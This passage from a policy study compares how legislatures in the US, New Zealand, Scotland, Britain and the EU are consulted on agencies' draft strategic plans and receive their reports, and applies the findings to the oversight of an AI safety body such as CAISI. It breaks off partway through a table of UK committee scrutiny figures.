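The first round, in 1997, seems to have gone best. GAO testified that year that agencies and Congress were using the consultations to work together, and cited correspondence involving the Speaker of the House and the majority leaders as a sign of Congress's commitment. GAO's *Managing For Results* found that the September plans had at least some discussion of every element the Act required, and that many elements were substantially better than in the drafts.

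The comparison can't separate the effect of Congress's advice from that of the extra months agencies had to work on their plans. GAO was also checking whether the plans contained the required elements, and an agency could include all of those without changing any priorities at a committee's request.

Later evidence is less favourable. The Senate committee behind the 2010 Act concluded that agencies had not adequately considered Congress's views. According to GAO's June 2013 account of the committee's findings, agencies often consulted Congress only after their plans had been substantially drafted and reviewed within the executive branch. By then several offices had agreed on the text, so accepting a suggestion from Congress meant going back to all of them.

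The committee did not measure how often this happened, so its finding is better evidence that the problem was familiar than of how common it was. The remedy was also indirect, because Congress asked for more frequent consultation and a written account of what agencies had done with its views but did not require agencies to consult earlier.

In April 2013, GAO examined 102 priority goals, two-year targets that large agencies choose from among their performance goals. It compared what 24 agencies had published by December 2012 with the requirements of the 2010 Act. Nineteen agencies said they had included Congress when developing their goals, but only one, the Small Business Administration, described the input it had received.

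The other agencies were vague. The Defense and Transportation departments said they had incorporated congressional input as appropriate. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported that it had begun consulting in November 2011 but did not explain how the consultations had influenced its plan. The Education Department went further by describing whom it had consulted on each goal, which for several goals included Congress, but it did not report what those consulted had said.

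Staff at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told GAO that one reason for this was that agencies were uncomfortable publishing Congress's input, partly because they did not want to characterise competing or conflicting interests there. This is plausible, because if a committee's chair and its senior minority member want opposite things, an agency that explains how it chose between them will offend at least one of the people who control its budget. Two of the 2010 reforms therefore work against each other, since an agency that listens to both parties has more disagreements to describe. Committees could reduce the problem by publishing their own written comments, so that the agency only has to give its reply.

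In its wider review of June 2013, GAO found "little evidence that meaningful consultations occurred" on strategic plans and priority goals. This is the most damaging finding about the American system, but it calls for some caution because agencies had worked under the new rules for little more than two years and GAO relied heavily on what they had written down. Some agencies may have held useful meetings without publishing anything about them, while the 19 that mentioned Congress may have held only one briefing each.

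The figures also don't show whether committees took much interest. In June 2012 GAO had written a guide to the consultations at Congress's request, with questions for members and their staff to ask, so at least some people in Congress wanted to use the consultations. But a count of what agencies published can't be used to estimate q, the share of serious errors that legislators catch, or how often an agency changed a plan because of a comment. The American evidence therefore shows that a general duty to consult is easy to satisfy on paper, but not whether consultation with a firm timetable and an interested committee would work.

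GAO's figures are from 2012 and 2013, so they don't show how well agencies consulted Congress in the 2022 and 2026 planning rounds. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) covers the yearly strategic reviews, but it mentions that the Treasury gathered views from about 80 leaders across the department to prepare for its 2026 plan. GAO wasn't assessing consultation with Congress, so this figure isn't evidence that the Treasury neglected it.

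The findings on strategic reviews still show a risk in relying on a general planning law. Of the four agencies GAO examined, only the Department of Homeland Security carried out a review in 2025, although the law required all four to. Officials at the General Services Administration said that OMB had told them not to, but had no document to prove it. OMB's guidance fully covered ten of the 15 legal requirements for the reviews. Three of the four agencies said they relied on that guidance to comply with the law, so an agency may easily overlook a requirement that OMB leaves out.

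### The White House sees the draft first

The timetable in OMB's *Agency Strategic Planning* (2025) set dates for White House review of the 2026 plans but none for consulting Congress. Agencies had to submit drafts of their mission statement, goals and objective areas by 30 May 2025. They received comments over the summer, submitted a full draft in September and sent a final draft for clearance by 3 December. Publication was due in February 2026.

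OMB reminded agencies that their plans had to satisfy section 306 and recommended a paragraph on how they had considered the views of Congress and other interested parties. One paragraph leaves little room to explain how a department responded to several committees with different views. OMB's Obama-era guidance had a separate question on what input agencies should seek outside the executive branch, and when. The 2025 guidance has no such question, but OMB shortened and reorganised the whole document, so the omission may not reflect a decision to sideline Congress.

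Presidents of both parties have wanted to see agencies' plans early. Under Clinton, OMB required agencies to send it an advance copy at least 45 days before sending a plan to Congress. In 2011, however, OMB told agencies to consult Congress on the subjects of their priority goals before sending draft goals to OMB. This sequence gave legislators a chance to comment before the White House had taken a position, and a statute could require it permanently.

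Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed on 18 February 2025, extended White House clearance to independent regulatory agencies. Congress designed these agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, to have some distance from the president. According to the Federal Register's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), their chairs must submit strategic plans to OMB "for clearance prior to finalization". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025) described the order more broadly, as requiring all agencies to consult the White House on their priorities and strategic plans. The order changed little for the Commerce Department, because ordinary departments already sent their plans to OMB, but it would matter a great deal to an AI regulator that Congress set up as an independent commission.

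The order also lets OMB adjust how independent regulatory agencies spend their money and forbid spending on particular activities, where the law allows. An AI regulator might therefore keep a testing programme in its plan but lose the money for it. The order gives the president and the attorney general the final say within the executive branch on what the law means. If the regulator believed that section 306 required it to show Congress an early draft, and the attorney general disagreed, its staff could not present their own reading as the government's position.

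Agencies must still consult Congress under the order, because a president can't repeal a statute by executive order and this order requires officials to apply it consistently with existing law. But the order reduces what consultation can achieve. If an agency speaks to a committee before clearance, OMB may remove whatever the committee persuaded the agency to add. If the agency waits until after clearance, it can't freely accept suggestions, because any important change may have to go back to OMB. Either way, the committee may never learn whether the agency or the White House rejected its advice.

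The order can be defended on the grounds that the president is elected and ought to control the officials who exercise executive power. It also means that a committee commenting on a cleared draft knows the draft is settled administration policy, not a proposal the White House might later disown. But this helps the committee more in bargaining over the budget than in improving the plan. If Congress wants consultation to affect the text, it could require an AI safety body to send its draft to the named committees on the day the draft goes to OMB, and later to list the changes made after that date.

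### Whether the law reaches an AI safety body

Section 306 applies to every "Executive agency", meaning whole departments, government corporations and independent establishments, except the Central Intelligence Agency, GAO and two postal bodies. CAISI is a small part of the Commerce Department, so the department, rather than CAISI, must publish a plan and consult Congress.

Commerce can do both without mentioning CAISI. The law requires goals covering a department's major functions, and OMB recommends two to five strategic goals, each with two to five objectives. Under that guidance, Commerce would have at most 25 objectives to cover all its work, which also includes the census, the weather service and the patent office. CAISI, with a budget of about $10 million a year, is not guaranteed a place among them.

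The general law would have done little to ensure that Congress was consulted about CAISI in its early years. Agencies published their 2022–2026 strategic plans in March 2022, and those plans were in force both when the institute began in 2023 and when its mission changed in June 2025. Unless Commerce had amended its plan to include the institute, the new mission did not conflict with the plan and so did not trigger consultation.

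An amendment wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Section 306 requires an agency to consult Congress when it adjusts its plan, but the agency's head decides whether a change of policy calls for an adjustment. The yearly performance plan has a similar weakness. It must cover each programme activity in the budget, but the executive prepares the budget, and the plan would have to deal with CAISI separately only if the centre were listed there as a programme activity.

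Congress can still make some use of the existing law. GAO's *Agency Strategic Plan* reads section 306 as requiring consultation at least every two years and whenever an agency develops or adjusts a plan. On that reading, Commerce must consult the relevant committees at least once during the Congress that begins in January 2027. Committee members could then ask for a goal on AI testing, and Commerce's next plan would have to describe how its goals took account of their views. Commerce could refuse to add the goal, but the same Congress controls its funding.

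If Congress made an AI safety body independent, section 306 would apply to it directly, so the body would have its own strategic plan rather than being lost in a larger department's. But under the general timetable, a body created in early 2027 would not have to publish its first plan until February 2030, after almost three years of testing models, unless its own Act set an earlier date.

A small independent body might also be exempted from the duty to consult Congress. OMB may exempt any agency that spends $20 million a year or less from the requirements for strategic plans, performance plans and performance reports. A separate agency with CAISI's present budget would qualify, even if Congress doubled that budget. By granting the exemption, the White House could end the body's duty to consult Congress without asking Congress first. An Act for such a body should therefore either rule out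 the exemption or contain its own duty to consult, with a date for the first plan.

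## Consulting parliaments on draft plans in Britain, New Zealand and the European Union

Other legislatures have adopted some requirements that the American duty to consult lacks. New Zealand sets a deadline for its Auditor-General to submit a draft plan, and Britain requires its financial regulators to reply to committees in writing. The results are uneven and seem to depend at least as much on whether a committee has time to read the drafts as on how the duty is worded.

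### New Zealand's Auditor-General

New Zealand's Auditor-General checks how public bodies spend money and how well they perform, and is an officer of Parliament, not part of the government. Section 36 of New Zealand Legislation's *Public Audit Act 2001* (2001), in the version of 1 January 2026, takes the office's yearly work programme through Parliament in draft:

1. At least 60 days before the financial year begins, the Auditor-General sends a draft annual plan to the Speaker.
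2. The Speaker presents the draft to the House as soon as reasonably practicable, and committees can consider it.
3. The Auditor-General considers any comments from the Speaker or a committee and may amend the plan.
4. If the Speaker or a committee asked for a change of priorities that the Auditor-General didn't make, the plan must indicate the nature of that change.
5. The Auditor-General presents the finished plan to the Speaker before the year begins, and the Speaker presents it to the House.

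The Auditor-General makes the final decision, which fits the office's separate duty to act independently. This prevents a committee from forcing the office to investigate a political rival's favourite project. But the Auditor-General can't reject a request in secret, because the plan shows which of Parliament's requests were left out. The Act doesn't require reasons, so a one-line entry would probably satisfy it.

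In its annual report, the office must then describe how it carried out the plan. The Finance and Expenditure Committee examines the office's performance each year after receiving that report (Goldsmith 2017). The committee also discusses the draft plan, so it can compare what the office did with what it had promised.

This kind of consultation causes almost no delay, since the current plan runs until the new year starts, but staff must write each plan at least two months before it takes effect. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Request for your feedback* (2025) asked for comments on the 2025/26 draft by 21 May 2025, which left the office just under six weeks to finish the plan. It also warned that a new Auditor-General would take office in July and might amend the programme. Section 36 has no rule for amendments made during the year, so Parliament might not see them in draft.

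### What New Zealand's committees said

The office publishes an account of the comments it receives. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Response to feedback on our draft annual plan* for 2021/22, the Finance and Expenditure Committee suggested looking at how efficiently the public housing agency, Kāinga Ora, was delivering its projects, and at the quality of the social housing it built. The committee suggested what to examine and left the method to the auditors.

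Consultation produced less in other years. For 2022/23, the Office of the Auditor-General reported that the committee was interested in planned work on performance reporting and education. For 2023/24, three other committees sent the office an acknowledgement. For 2024/25, the Finance and Expenditure Committee invited the office to discuss the draft, found it well considered and proposed no changes. It passed the draft on to the other select committees, but none of them replied to the office. The office has a duty to disclose rejected requests, but it had none to disclose that year.

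The office changed its 2024/25 plan because of comments from outside Parliament. It had proposed to examine who was leading efforts to protect integrity in sport. Sport New Zealand, the government's sports agency, suggested giving a new integrity commission time to establish itself first, and the office dropped the project. Instead, it planned to audit how public sector leaders build a culture of integrity.

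Sport New Zealand had a respectable reason, and the replacement may well have been the better audit. But the agency probably had a more direct interest in that project than any committee did. When an affected organisation sends a reasoned objection and committees send nothing, the office hears only one side, even if it treats every comment fairly.

The procedure may still work even though the committees were silent. The office draws on concerns raised by members of Parliament before it writes the draft, so Parliament has some influence earlier. The Finance and Expenditure Committee also built some of the office's topics into its own scrutiny plan for 2024/25. A draft can therefore help legislators decide what to investigate themselves, which counting amended plans would not show.

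### Scotland's officeholders

At the time of its 2025 review, the Scottish Parliament had seven officeholders that answered to it instead of to ministers, including an ombudsman for complaints about public services, an information commissioner and a human rights commission. Their strategic plans cover four years, so they are more like what an AI safety body would produce than New Zealand's annual programme is.

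For example, under *The Scottish Information Commissioner* (2014), part of Scotland's freedom of information law, the commissioner must send a draft plan to the Scottish Parliamentary Corporate Body (SPCB), a small group of members that runs the Parliament as an organisation and sets the officeholders' budgets. The draft must also go to the Keeper of the Records of Scotland and anyone else the commissioner thinks appropriate, which can include a committee. The commissioner must invite and consider comments, then lay the plan in Parliament before the four-year period begins. *The Commissioner for Ethical Standards in Public Life in Scotland* (2010) has almost the same wording but does not require the commissioner to consult the Keeper.

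The Scottish rule is stronger than New Zealand's in that if the Information Commissioner revises a plan partway through the four years, the revised plan must go through the same steps. If a rule like this had applied to CAISI in 2025, the executive would have had to show Congress a draft of the center's new mission.

It is weaker in other respects. It sets no minimum time for comments and doesn't require the commissioner to say which ones were rejected. The only parliamentary group guaranteed to receive the draft is the one that funds the commissioner's office, and the commissioner can choose not to send it to any subject committee.

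That choice of reader seems to have shaped the comments in 2024, when the officeholders had until the end of March to lay their plans. The corporate body's staff prepared three briefing papers, each covering two drafts. One of them, SPCB's *Officeholders* (2024), summarised the priorities of the ombudsman and the Scottish Human Rights Commission, but the concerns it raised were about money. The Commission expected up to £150,000 a year for new duties under a children's rights law and might ask for more for local monitoring and inquiries.

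The SPCB (2024) discussed both drafts on 22 February. According to the minutes, members were concerned that the Commission planned a considerable amount of work that might cost more, and they then "noted" both plans. On 21 March, ten days before the deadline, the SPCB met the information and children's commissioners and noted their plans too. The minutes record no request to change a priority in any of the four plans.

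Minutes are brief, and officials may have raised points informally. The first of the round's three briefing papers, from the SPCB, mentions that recent meetings with two other officeholders had covered issues in their plans. But ten days is little time to rewrite a four-year plan, so any serious advice would have needed to come before the formal discussion.

The status of the comments was also unclear. On 4 March the Scottish Human Rights Commission (2024) recorded that a letter from the corporate body had confirmed the plan's "acceptance", although the law gives the corporate body no power to accept or reject a plan. The Commission's members were not due to meet the corporate body until three days later. The corporate body tells officeholders that commenting on a plan doesn't guarantee money for it. An officeholder could therefore believe that Parliament has approved a programme it has not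 agreed to fund.

### The Scottish Parliament's 2025 review

In June 2025 a special committee, the SPCB Supported Bodies Landscape Review Committee (2025), finished a review of how the Parliament oversees these bodies. After taking evidence for about six months, it concluded that the failings in oversight came mainly from "overstretched capacity" in the corporate body and the committees. It argued that just telling them to do more would not improve oversight enough.

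The evidence supports that diagnosis. The Ethical Standards Commissioner told the review that committee resources were stretched, and a member of the corporate body said committees had to fit this scrutiny around heavy legislative work. The Human Rights Commission complained instead that one committee's scrutiny of its strategic plan did not necessarily connect with decisions about its budget. The commission's chair added that the budget was annual while the plan covered four years.

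The review recommended giving one committee responsibility for all the officeholders, as a pilot lasting one parliamentary session. That committee would scrutinise their reports and their strategic plans, but the plans only after they had been laid before Parliament. For most of the bodies, these changes were meant to improve scrutiny of finished plans, not consultation on drafts. For the Human Rights Commission, however, the review recommended that it ask committees and members every year for views on its work programme, as the Auditor General for Scotland already does.

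Ian Elliott of the University of Glasgow warned the review that a dedicated committee could create a two-tier system, in which a few commissioners receive close scrutiny and other public bodies escape it. This is a fair objection to special treatment for Parliament's own officeholders, but it is weaker for an AI safety body if general committees would struggle with the body's technical work.

The new Parliament followed the recommendation only in part. SPICe Spotlight's *Scottish Parliament Committees* (2026) reported that in June 2026 members assigned scrutiny of the officeholders' performance to the Public Audit Committee and scrutiny of their budgets to the Finance and Public Administration Committee. These clear responsibilities should help, but separate committees still judge whether a plan is sensible and whether it is affordable. The next round of four-year plans is due by the end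 of March 2028.

### Britain's financial regulators

The most relevant British precedent for a body that deals with powerful companies comes from financial regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Section 38 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* (2023), which took effect on 29 August 2023, gives each regulator two duties to Parliament.

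When either regulator publishes draft rules or certain other proposals for consultation, it must notify the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. It must also notify a Lords committee and a joint committee of both Houses, if Parliament has given them the task and they have told the regulator so. In the notice, the regulator must identify any parts of the consultation that explain how the proposals advance its objectives, so that committees don't have to search a long technical document for them.

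Under the second duty, if a committee of either House, or a joint committee, responds to a public consultation, the regulator must send the committee's chair a written reply. The regulator may leave out information if it believes publication would be against the public interest. Section 38 doesn't set a minimum period for comments or a deadline for the reply, and the regulator makes the final decision.

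The duty to reply is stronger than anything in the Scottish law, but the duty to notify has two limits. A committee learns of a proposal only once the regulator has published it, so banks and their lobbyists can read it at least as early as members of Parliament. Both duties also apply only if the regulator publishes a proposal. Section 38 doesn't require a regulator to consult on its strategic plan, so it could adopt a new strategy without showing anyone a draft, unless another law required it to.

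According to the official notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023*, most new financial regulation was made at EU level while Britain was in the European Union. After Britain left, its own regulators took on much more of the detailed rule-making. Parliament wanted these duties because it was leaving important decisions to unelected bodies and needed a way to question those decisions before they became final.

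The Treasury Committee set up a Sub-Committee on Financial Services Regulations in June 2022, 14 months before section 38 gave it any such right. *The work of the Sub-Committee on Financial Services Regulations* (Treasury Committee, 2024) describes how the sub-committee sifts the regulators' consultations and follows up some of them. That report and the committee's 2023 report together mention eight sifts from October 2022 to January 2024, roughly one every two months. The sub-committee also kept a list of the consultation papers it was tracking. In January 2024 the list still showed further work from the October 2022 sift, on whether banks should have to repay customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters.

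Regulators paid attention to the sub-committee's letters. When the PRA (2023) published its final policy on one set of rules, it recorded the questions that the sub-committee's chair had sent in August 2022 and a further letter from May 2023. In May 2024 the FCA answered the sub-committee about a consultation on FCA enforcement powers, addressing whether outside firms that supply services to the financial industry had known about the proposals. The FCA said that it had emailed more than 300 organisations on the day of publication and had taken appropriate steps.

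In that reply, the FCA defended what it had already done. The sub-committee got an explanation it could publish or challenge, but the reply doesn't show that the FCA changed anything. Overall, the record is better evidence that a persistent committee gets answers than that it gets different rules. The sub-committee was already persistent before the Act obliged regulators to reply, and had been writing to them for a year. That obligation still helps less determined committees and prevents less cooperative regulators from ignoring their letters.

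### Europol

Europol, the European Union's police agency, is an executive body that handles secret information, so it resembles an AI safety body more than an auditor does. Its founding law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/794* (2016), included rules on parliamentary scrutiny to make the agency more accountable to EU citizens. A Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, made up of members of the European Parliament and national parliaments, carries out this scrutiny. In *A Watchdog over Europe's Policemen*, Kreilinger (2017) traced the group's creation to an April 2017 agreement between the speakers of those parliaments.

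The group can question Europol's executive director and the chair of its management board, according to the European Parliament's *Europol Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group*. The management board, made up of representatives of the member states and the European Commission, must consult the group before adopting Europol's multiannual programme, which sets out the agency's goals and resources for several years. The board must adopt the programme by 30 November each year, but the regulation sets no minimum period for the group's comments.

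A 2022 amendment strengthened the right by requiring Europol to provide a "thorough justification" if its management board decides not to act on a point the group raised about the programme. This goes further than New Zealand's requirement that the Auditor-General disclose that a request was rejected, which doesn't require an explanation.

The group normally meets only twice a year, once in the country that holds the EU's rotating presidency and once at the European Parliament. Its members come from many parliaments and have other work at home, so a draft that arrives between meetings may get little collective discussion. National legislatures have an advantage because their committees can usually meet every week.

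### Ofcom and the Office for Environmental Protection

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has a different arrangement. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a minister can give Ofcom a statement of the government's strategic priorities for online safety. The minister must first consult Ofcom on a draft, allowing it at least 40 days to respond, and then lay the draft before Parliament. If either House votes against the draft within a further 40 days, the minister can't issue it. Ofcom must have regard to the final statement and publish what it proposes to do in response.

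Formally, this procedure gives Parliament more power than any of the consultation duties, and in Britain, unlike the United States, a single House can lawfully exercise it. But the House can only accept or reject the whole text, so a member who objects to one of ten priorities has to choose between rejecting all ten and letting that one through. The procedure also covers only the minister's priorities, not Ofcom's plan for meeting them, which may contain the choices that matter most to a company or a user.

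The Office for Environmental Protection (OEP) checks whether public authorities in England and Northern Ireland comply with environmental law. The Environment Act 2021 requires it to prepare a strategy, consult whomever it considers appropriate and lay the final strategy before Parliament. Members can debate the strategy, but no rule entitles them to see the draft.

The same Act sets stricter rules for ministers. The minister may issue guidance on the OEP's enforcement policy, but must first lay a draft before Parliament. If either House passes a resolution about the draft or a committee makes recommendations on it within 21 sitting days, the minister must lay a response. This combination of a fixed period and a duty to respond is close to the consultation that an AI safety body's plan would need. Parliament used it to protect the OEP's independence from ministers, and did not apply it to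 the OEP's own strategy.

### Whether only parliaments' own watchdogs are bound

| What legislators see | Time for comments | Duty to answer | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand Auditor-General's draft annual plan | Draft due at least 60 days before the year begins | The plan must indicate requested changes that were not made | Auditor-General |
| Scottish officeholders' draft four-year plans | None set | None beyond considering the comments | Officeholder |
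| FCA and PRA consultations, after publication | Not set by section 38 | Written reply to the committee's chair | Regulator |
| Europol's draft multiannual programme | None set, but adoption is due by 30 November | Thorough justification for points not taken up | Management board |
| Ministers' draft priorities for Ofcom | 40 days | None to Parliament | Minister, unless either House votes against |
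| OEP's finished strategy | None | None | OEP |
| Ministers' draft guidance to the OEP | 21 sitting days | Response laid before Parliament | Minister |

Several watchdogs with strong consultation duties serve the parliament itself, including those in New Zealand, Scotland and the Australian state of Victoria. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Annual Plan 2026–27* (2026) records that the office consulted the state parliament's Public Accounts and Estimates Committee, as the Audit Act 1994 requires. These arrangements are politically easy because no minister stands between the watchdog and the parliament. The watchdogs also exist largely to help legislators hold the government to account, so it is natural to ask legislators what they need.

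But the pattern does not hold for the duty to answer. Europol and the two financial regulators must give legislators more substantive replies than the Scottish officeholders must, although none of the three is a parliamentary watchdog. The pattern holds better for the duty to share draft plans (as distinct from draft rules), with Europol the only exception among these cases. Even that is only a tendency, since the cases are few and were chosen because they looked relevant.

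A better explanation may be that parliaments ask to be consulted when no minister fully answers to them for the decision. An Auditor-General deliberately has no minister. The FCA and PRA write rules that ministers don't approve line by line. Europol's management board represents many governments, and no single parliament can hold the whole board to account. The OEP doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is also considerably independent of ministers but doesn't have to show Parliament its draft strategy. Parliament may have feared that political comment would weaken a body whose job is to enforce the law against public authorities.

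If this explanation is right, prior consultation is hardest to introduce for an AI safety body inside a government department, because a minister can object that Parliament can already question ministers about the plan. That objection is weakened by the fact that ministers don't reliably give full answers. The July 2025 reply about the AI Security Institute shows how easily they can avoid a question.

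### Adapting the design to a body under a minister

Nothing in these laws suggests that consultation is impossible for a body under a minister. Ministers already have to submit drafts of their priorities for Ofcom and their guidance to the OEP, and this has not seriously harmed either regulator. However, a body's place under a minister does affect who must carry out the duty. The Scottish model assumes that the person who receives the comments can act on them. The head of the AI Security Institute may not be able to, because the institute is part of a department and its officials speak for their minister. If the minister approves the plan, the minister must also have the duty to consider comments and explain rejections. Otherwise, the institute will only be able to report that someone else rejected them.

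An AI safety body's plan also mixes two kinds of decision that British law separates for Ofcom. The minister sets priorities, and Ofcom plans how to meet them. If a statute leaves testing methods to the AI safety body's experts, a committee can send comments on those methods directly to them, and the minister can't use the consultation as an excuse to rewrite the tests. New Zealand's committee follows a similar division in practice when it suggests what the Auditor-General should examine and lets the office decide how to conduct the audit.

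A body that regulates companies can still consult legislators on its draft plans, as the FCA and PRA do while regulating some of the largest firms in Britain. But it is harder for legislators to have as much influence on the draft as the companies. Even in New Zealand, where the organisations with a stake in the draft are mostly public bodies, Sport New Zealand had a project removed when the committees asked for no changes. Frontier developers have more at stake than Sport New Zealand did. If an AI safety body publishes its draft to everyone at once, as the British financial regulators do, developers can respond before a slow committee does. Sending the draft to a committee first would give legislators time to form a view before companies press theirs, though it would also lengthen the process.

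The New Zealand timetable is worth copying, because the current plan stays in force during the consultation, and a committee that misses the deadline loses its chance to comment but doesn't hold up the body's work. Without such a timetable, members can end up discussing a four-year plan ten days before it is due, as happened in Scotland. But New Zealand's 60 days cover the whole process, including the time the office needs for revisions, so a committee that meets irregularly or has to hire an outside expert to read the draft may need longer.

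A duty to consult a parliament doesn't ensure that it has people to read the draft plans. The Treasury Committee created a specialised sub-committee with a regular routine, and it obtained answers even before the law required them. Scotland had a legal duty to consult from the start but relied on a corporate body whose main concern was the budget. When Parliament creates a duty to consult on an AI safety body's plans, it would have to decide who reads the drafts, since the Scottish Parliament discovered its capacity problem only after officeholders had been laying plans before it for some 15 years.

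One British provision would need tightening before it could work for AI. The FCA may leave out of its reply any information that it decides would be against the public interest to publish. Financial rules are mostly public, so the FCA probably leaves out little. But an AI safety body works with details of unreleased models and of attacks that others could copy, so the same wording could let it leave most of the explanation out of its reply to a committee.

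## Relying on reports afterwards: the rules and the record

A committee that has no time to comment on a draft may still find time to read a report once something has gone wrong. Reporting afterwards is also much more common than consultation beforehand. The US executive branch must send Congress more than 3,000 different reports, and British regulators routinely publish annual reports. It is much harder to find out how many of these reports arrive and whether anyone reads them.

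### What a reporting duty has to settle

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports*, Congress may require officials to describe what they have done, study a problem, set out a plan or give notice of an upcoming decision. Only the first is purely reporting afterwards. Notice of a decision can work almost like consultation if it arrives early enough, so drafters should carefully choose the verb that states what officials must do.

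A reporting requirement in a statute is binding, but Congress puts many requirements in the committee reports that accompany bills. Those requirements lack the force of law unless a statute incorporates them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?* Agencies may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the committee. A committee can easily add a demand on a small unit such as CAISI to its report on the yearly spending bill, but an unfriendly administration can lawfully ignore the demand.

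The statute then has to say who writes the report. For CAISI this should be its director, since a report by the Secretary of Commerce could leave out such a small unit. An author who only has to "describe activities" can report only the successes. Requiring a list of abandoned tests, or of requests for access that developers refused, gives the author less choice about what to include.

The statute should also specify when the report is due and who receives it. Some reports recur and others are due only once. According to a law librarians' guide, LLSDC's *Sources for Finding Mandated Reports to Congress by U.S. Federal Agencies*, most go to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate unless the statute says otherwise. These officers are unlikely to read a technical report on model testing, so it is better for the statute to name the committees that should receive it.

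Reporting duties rarely require the legislature to do anything with the reports. In Britain, a minister may lay a regulator's annual report before Parliament, but no committee has to examine it. A committee that wants an answer from the government generally has to hold an inquiry and publish its own report, and the government is expected to reply within two months.

### Counting the reports Congress receives

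Congress passed the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act in 2022 to put these reports in one public place. Agencies must now also send each report to the Government Publishing Office (GPO), between 30 and 60 days after sending it to Congress, according to GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports*. GPO publishes the reports online, except classified reports and some others. Agencies began sending reports to GPO in October 2023. By spring 2026 it had more than 1,000 reports from 90 agencies, twice as many reports as 18 months earlier.

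The Clerk of the House keeps a separate, 476-page list of the reports that agencies owe. In July 2026 a transparency group tried to match 3,297 reporting requirements from that list with 1,057 published reports (Congressional Data Coalition, *Who is complying with the CMRA?*, 2026). The list and the reports share no reference number, and comparing legal citations matched only 22 per cent of the reports. The group then used a language model to identify the requirement each report was meant to meet, and checked the results against the citations, the wording and the agency's name. This matched 659 reports to 266 requirements.

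Only about 8 per cent of the listed requirements had a matching report in the public collection, but this doesn't show that agencies ignored the other 92 per cent. An agency may have sent its report to a committee and failed to give GPO a copy. The Act also covers reports owed to a whole chamber but excludes those owed only to a committee under older statutes, and it exempts several committees. Some reports may not have been due since 2023.

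The matching also missed some reports, which fall into 298 distinct groups. Even if every group belonged to a different requirement on the Clerk's list, the share would be only about 17 per cent. The Congressional Data Coalition tried strict and generous readings of the Act's scope, and under all of them most requirements that plausibly call for a deposit had none.

The Clerk's list is incomplete. It has no entries for four bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and it omits the Education Department's well-known yearly report on the condition of education. The group's software at first skipped six pages printed in a different orientation, so it missed every requirement for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. So a committee that can't find a report can't easily tell whether the agency failed to write it, sent it somewhere else or never owed it. None of these figures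 measures lateness.

The Act lets journalists and members of other committees read reports that might otherwise have stayed in one committee's files. But it did not change the original deadlines, and the time limit for sending GPO a copy starts only when Congress has the report. A statute for an AI safety body could avoid most of the problem by requiring the body to publish each unclassified report on its website the day it goes to Congress, along with a list of the reports it still owes.

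Agencies can also propose that Congress end reports they consider outdated or duplicative. The Congressional Research Service (2024), analysing a bill to change this process, expected OMB to keep modifying agencies' proposals to fit the president's policy preferences. A committee that values a report should therefore check who wants to end it.

### Reports that bypass the White House

An agency's parent department usually reviews its report before Congress sees it, and OMB often does too. Reviewers can correct mistakes and stop two departments from contradicting each other. They can also remove the information the committee most needs without the committee knowing.

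Congress has freed some agencies from part of this review. Section 250 of title 12 of the United States Code, which dates from 1974, lets several financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, send Congress their legislative recommendations, testimony and comments on bills without first having to submit them to any other officer or agency for review. The regulator must state that the views are its own and don't necessarily represent the president's. The section also covers the Comptroller of the Currency, whose office is part of the Treasury, so Congress can give this freedom to a bureau inside a department, such as CAISI.

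Section 250 does not mention regular performance reports, so a clause copied from it would protect what the head of an AI safety body told a hearing, but perhaps not the body's annual report. The law on the National Taxpayer Advocate, who takes up taxpayers' problems from inside the Internal Revenue Service, is a better model. The Advocate sends two reports a year directly to the tax committees, and the head of the service, the Treasury and OMB may not review them first. One report, due by the end of June, sets out the office's objectives for the fiscal year that begins in October, so Congress receives something close to a plan three months before it takes effect.

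The executive branch has never fully accepted clauses of this kind. In 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reviewed one covering the privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security and concluded that Congress could not use a reporting requirement to stop the president from supervising what a subordinate tells Congress. That opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind the courts. An administration that agreed with it might insist on seeing the report despite such a clause.

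A milder rule lets superiors comment on a report but not edit it. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government departments, give their half-yearly reports to the head of the department, who must pass them to Congress within 30 days and may attach comments. If an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the head must pass that report on within seven days. The department can point out what it considers errors, and Congress sees both sides of any dispute.

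Neither arrangement protects the author's job. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and in 2026 CAISI's head lost the post after four days. An official who expects the same treatment may soften a report even if no one else edits it. A clause on clearance therefore works best alongside some protection against dismissal, although how far Congress can restrict a president's power to dismiss officials is disputed.

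### Regulators that Parliament seldom examines

Britain has better evidence on what happens once reports arrive. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (February 2024) concluded that Parliament scrutinised about 90 regulators mostly in reaction to events, which left a "growing vacuum" in accountability. The committee itself had examined only seven of them in about three years. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)* (2024), Lord Cromwell, a committee member, said that every regulator should present its annual report to Parliament, answer questions on it and have the agreed actions followed up, but that this "just does not happen".

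The most detailed figures come from the Institute for Government, a think tank. In *Parliament and regulators*, Gill, Bishop and Parris (2024) searched the transcripts of select committee hearings from December 2019 to March 2024 for 116 regulators with statutory powers.

| What committees did with each regulator | Regulators |
|---|---|
| Questioned it at least once about its work as a whole | 35 |
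| Heard from it only on a particular issue, inquiry or appointment | 46 |
| Never called it | 35 |

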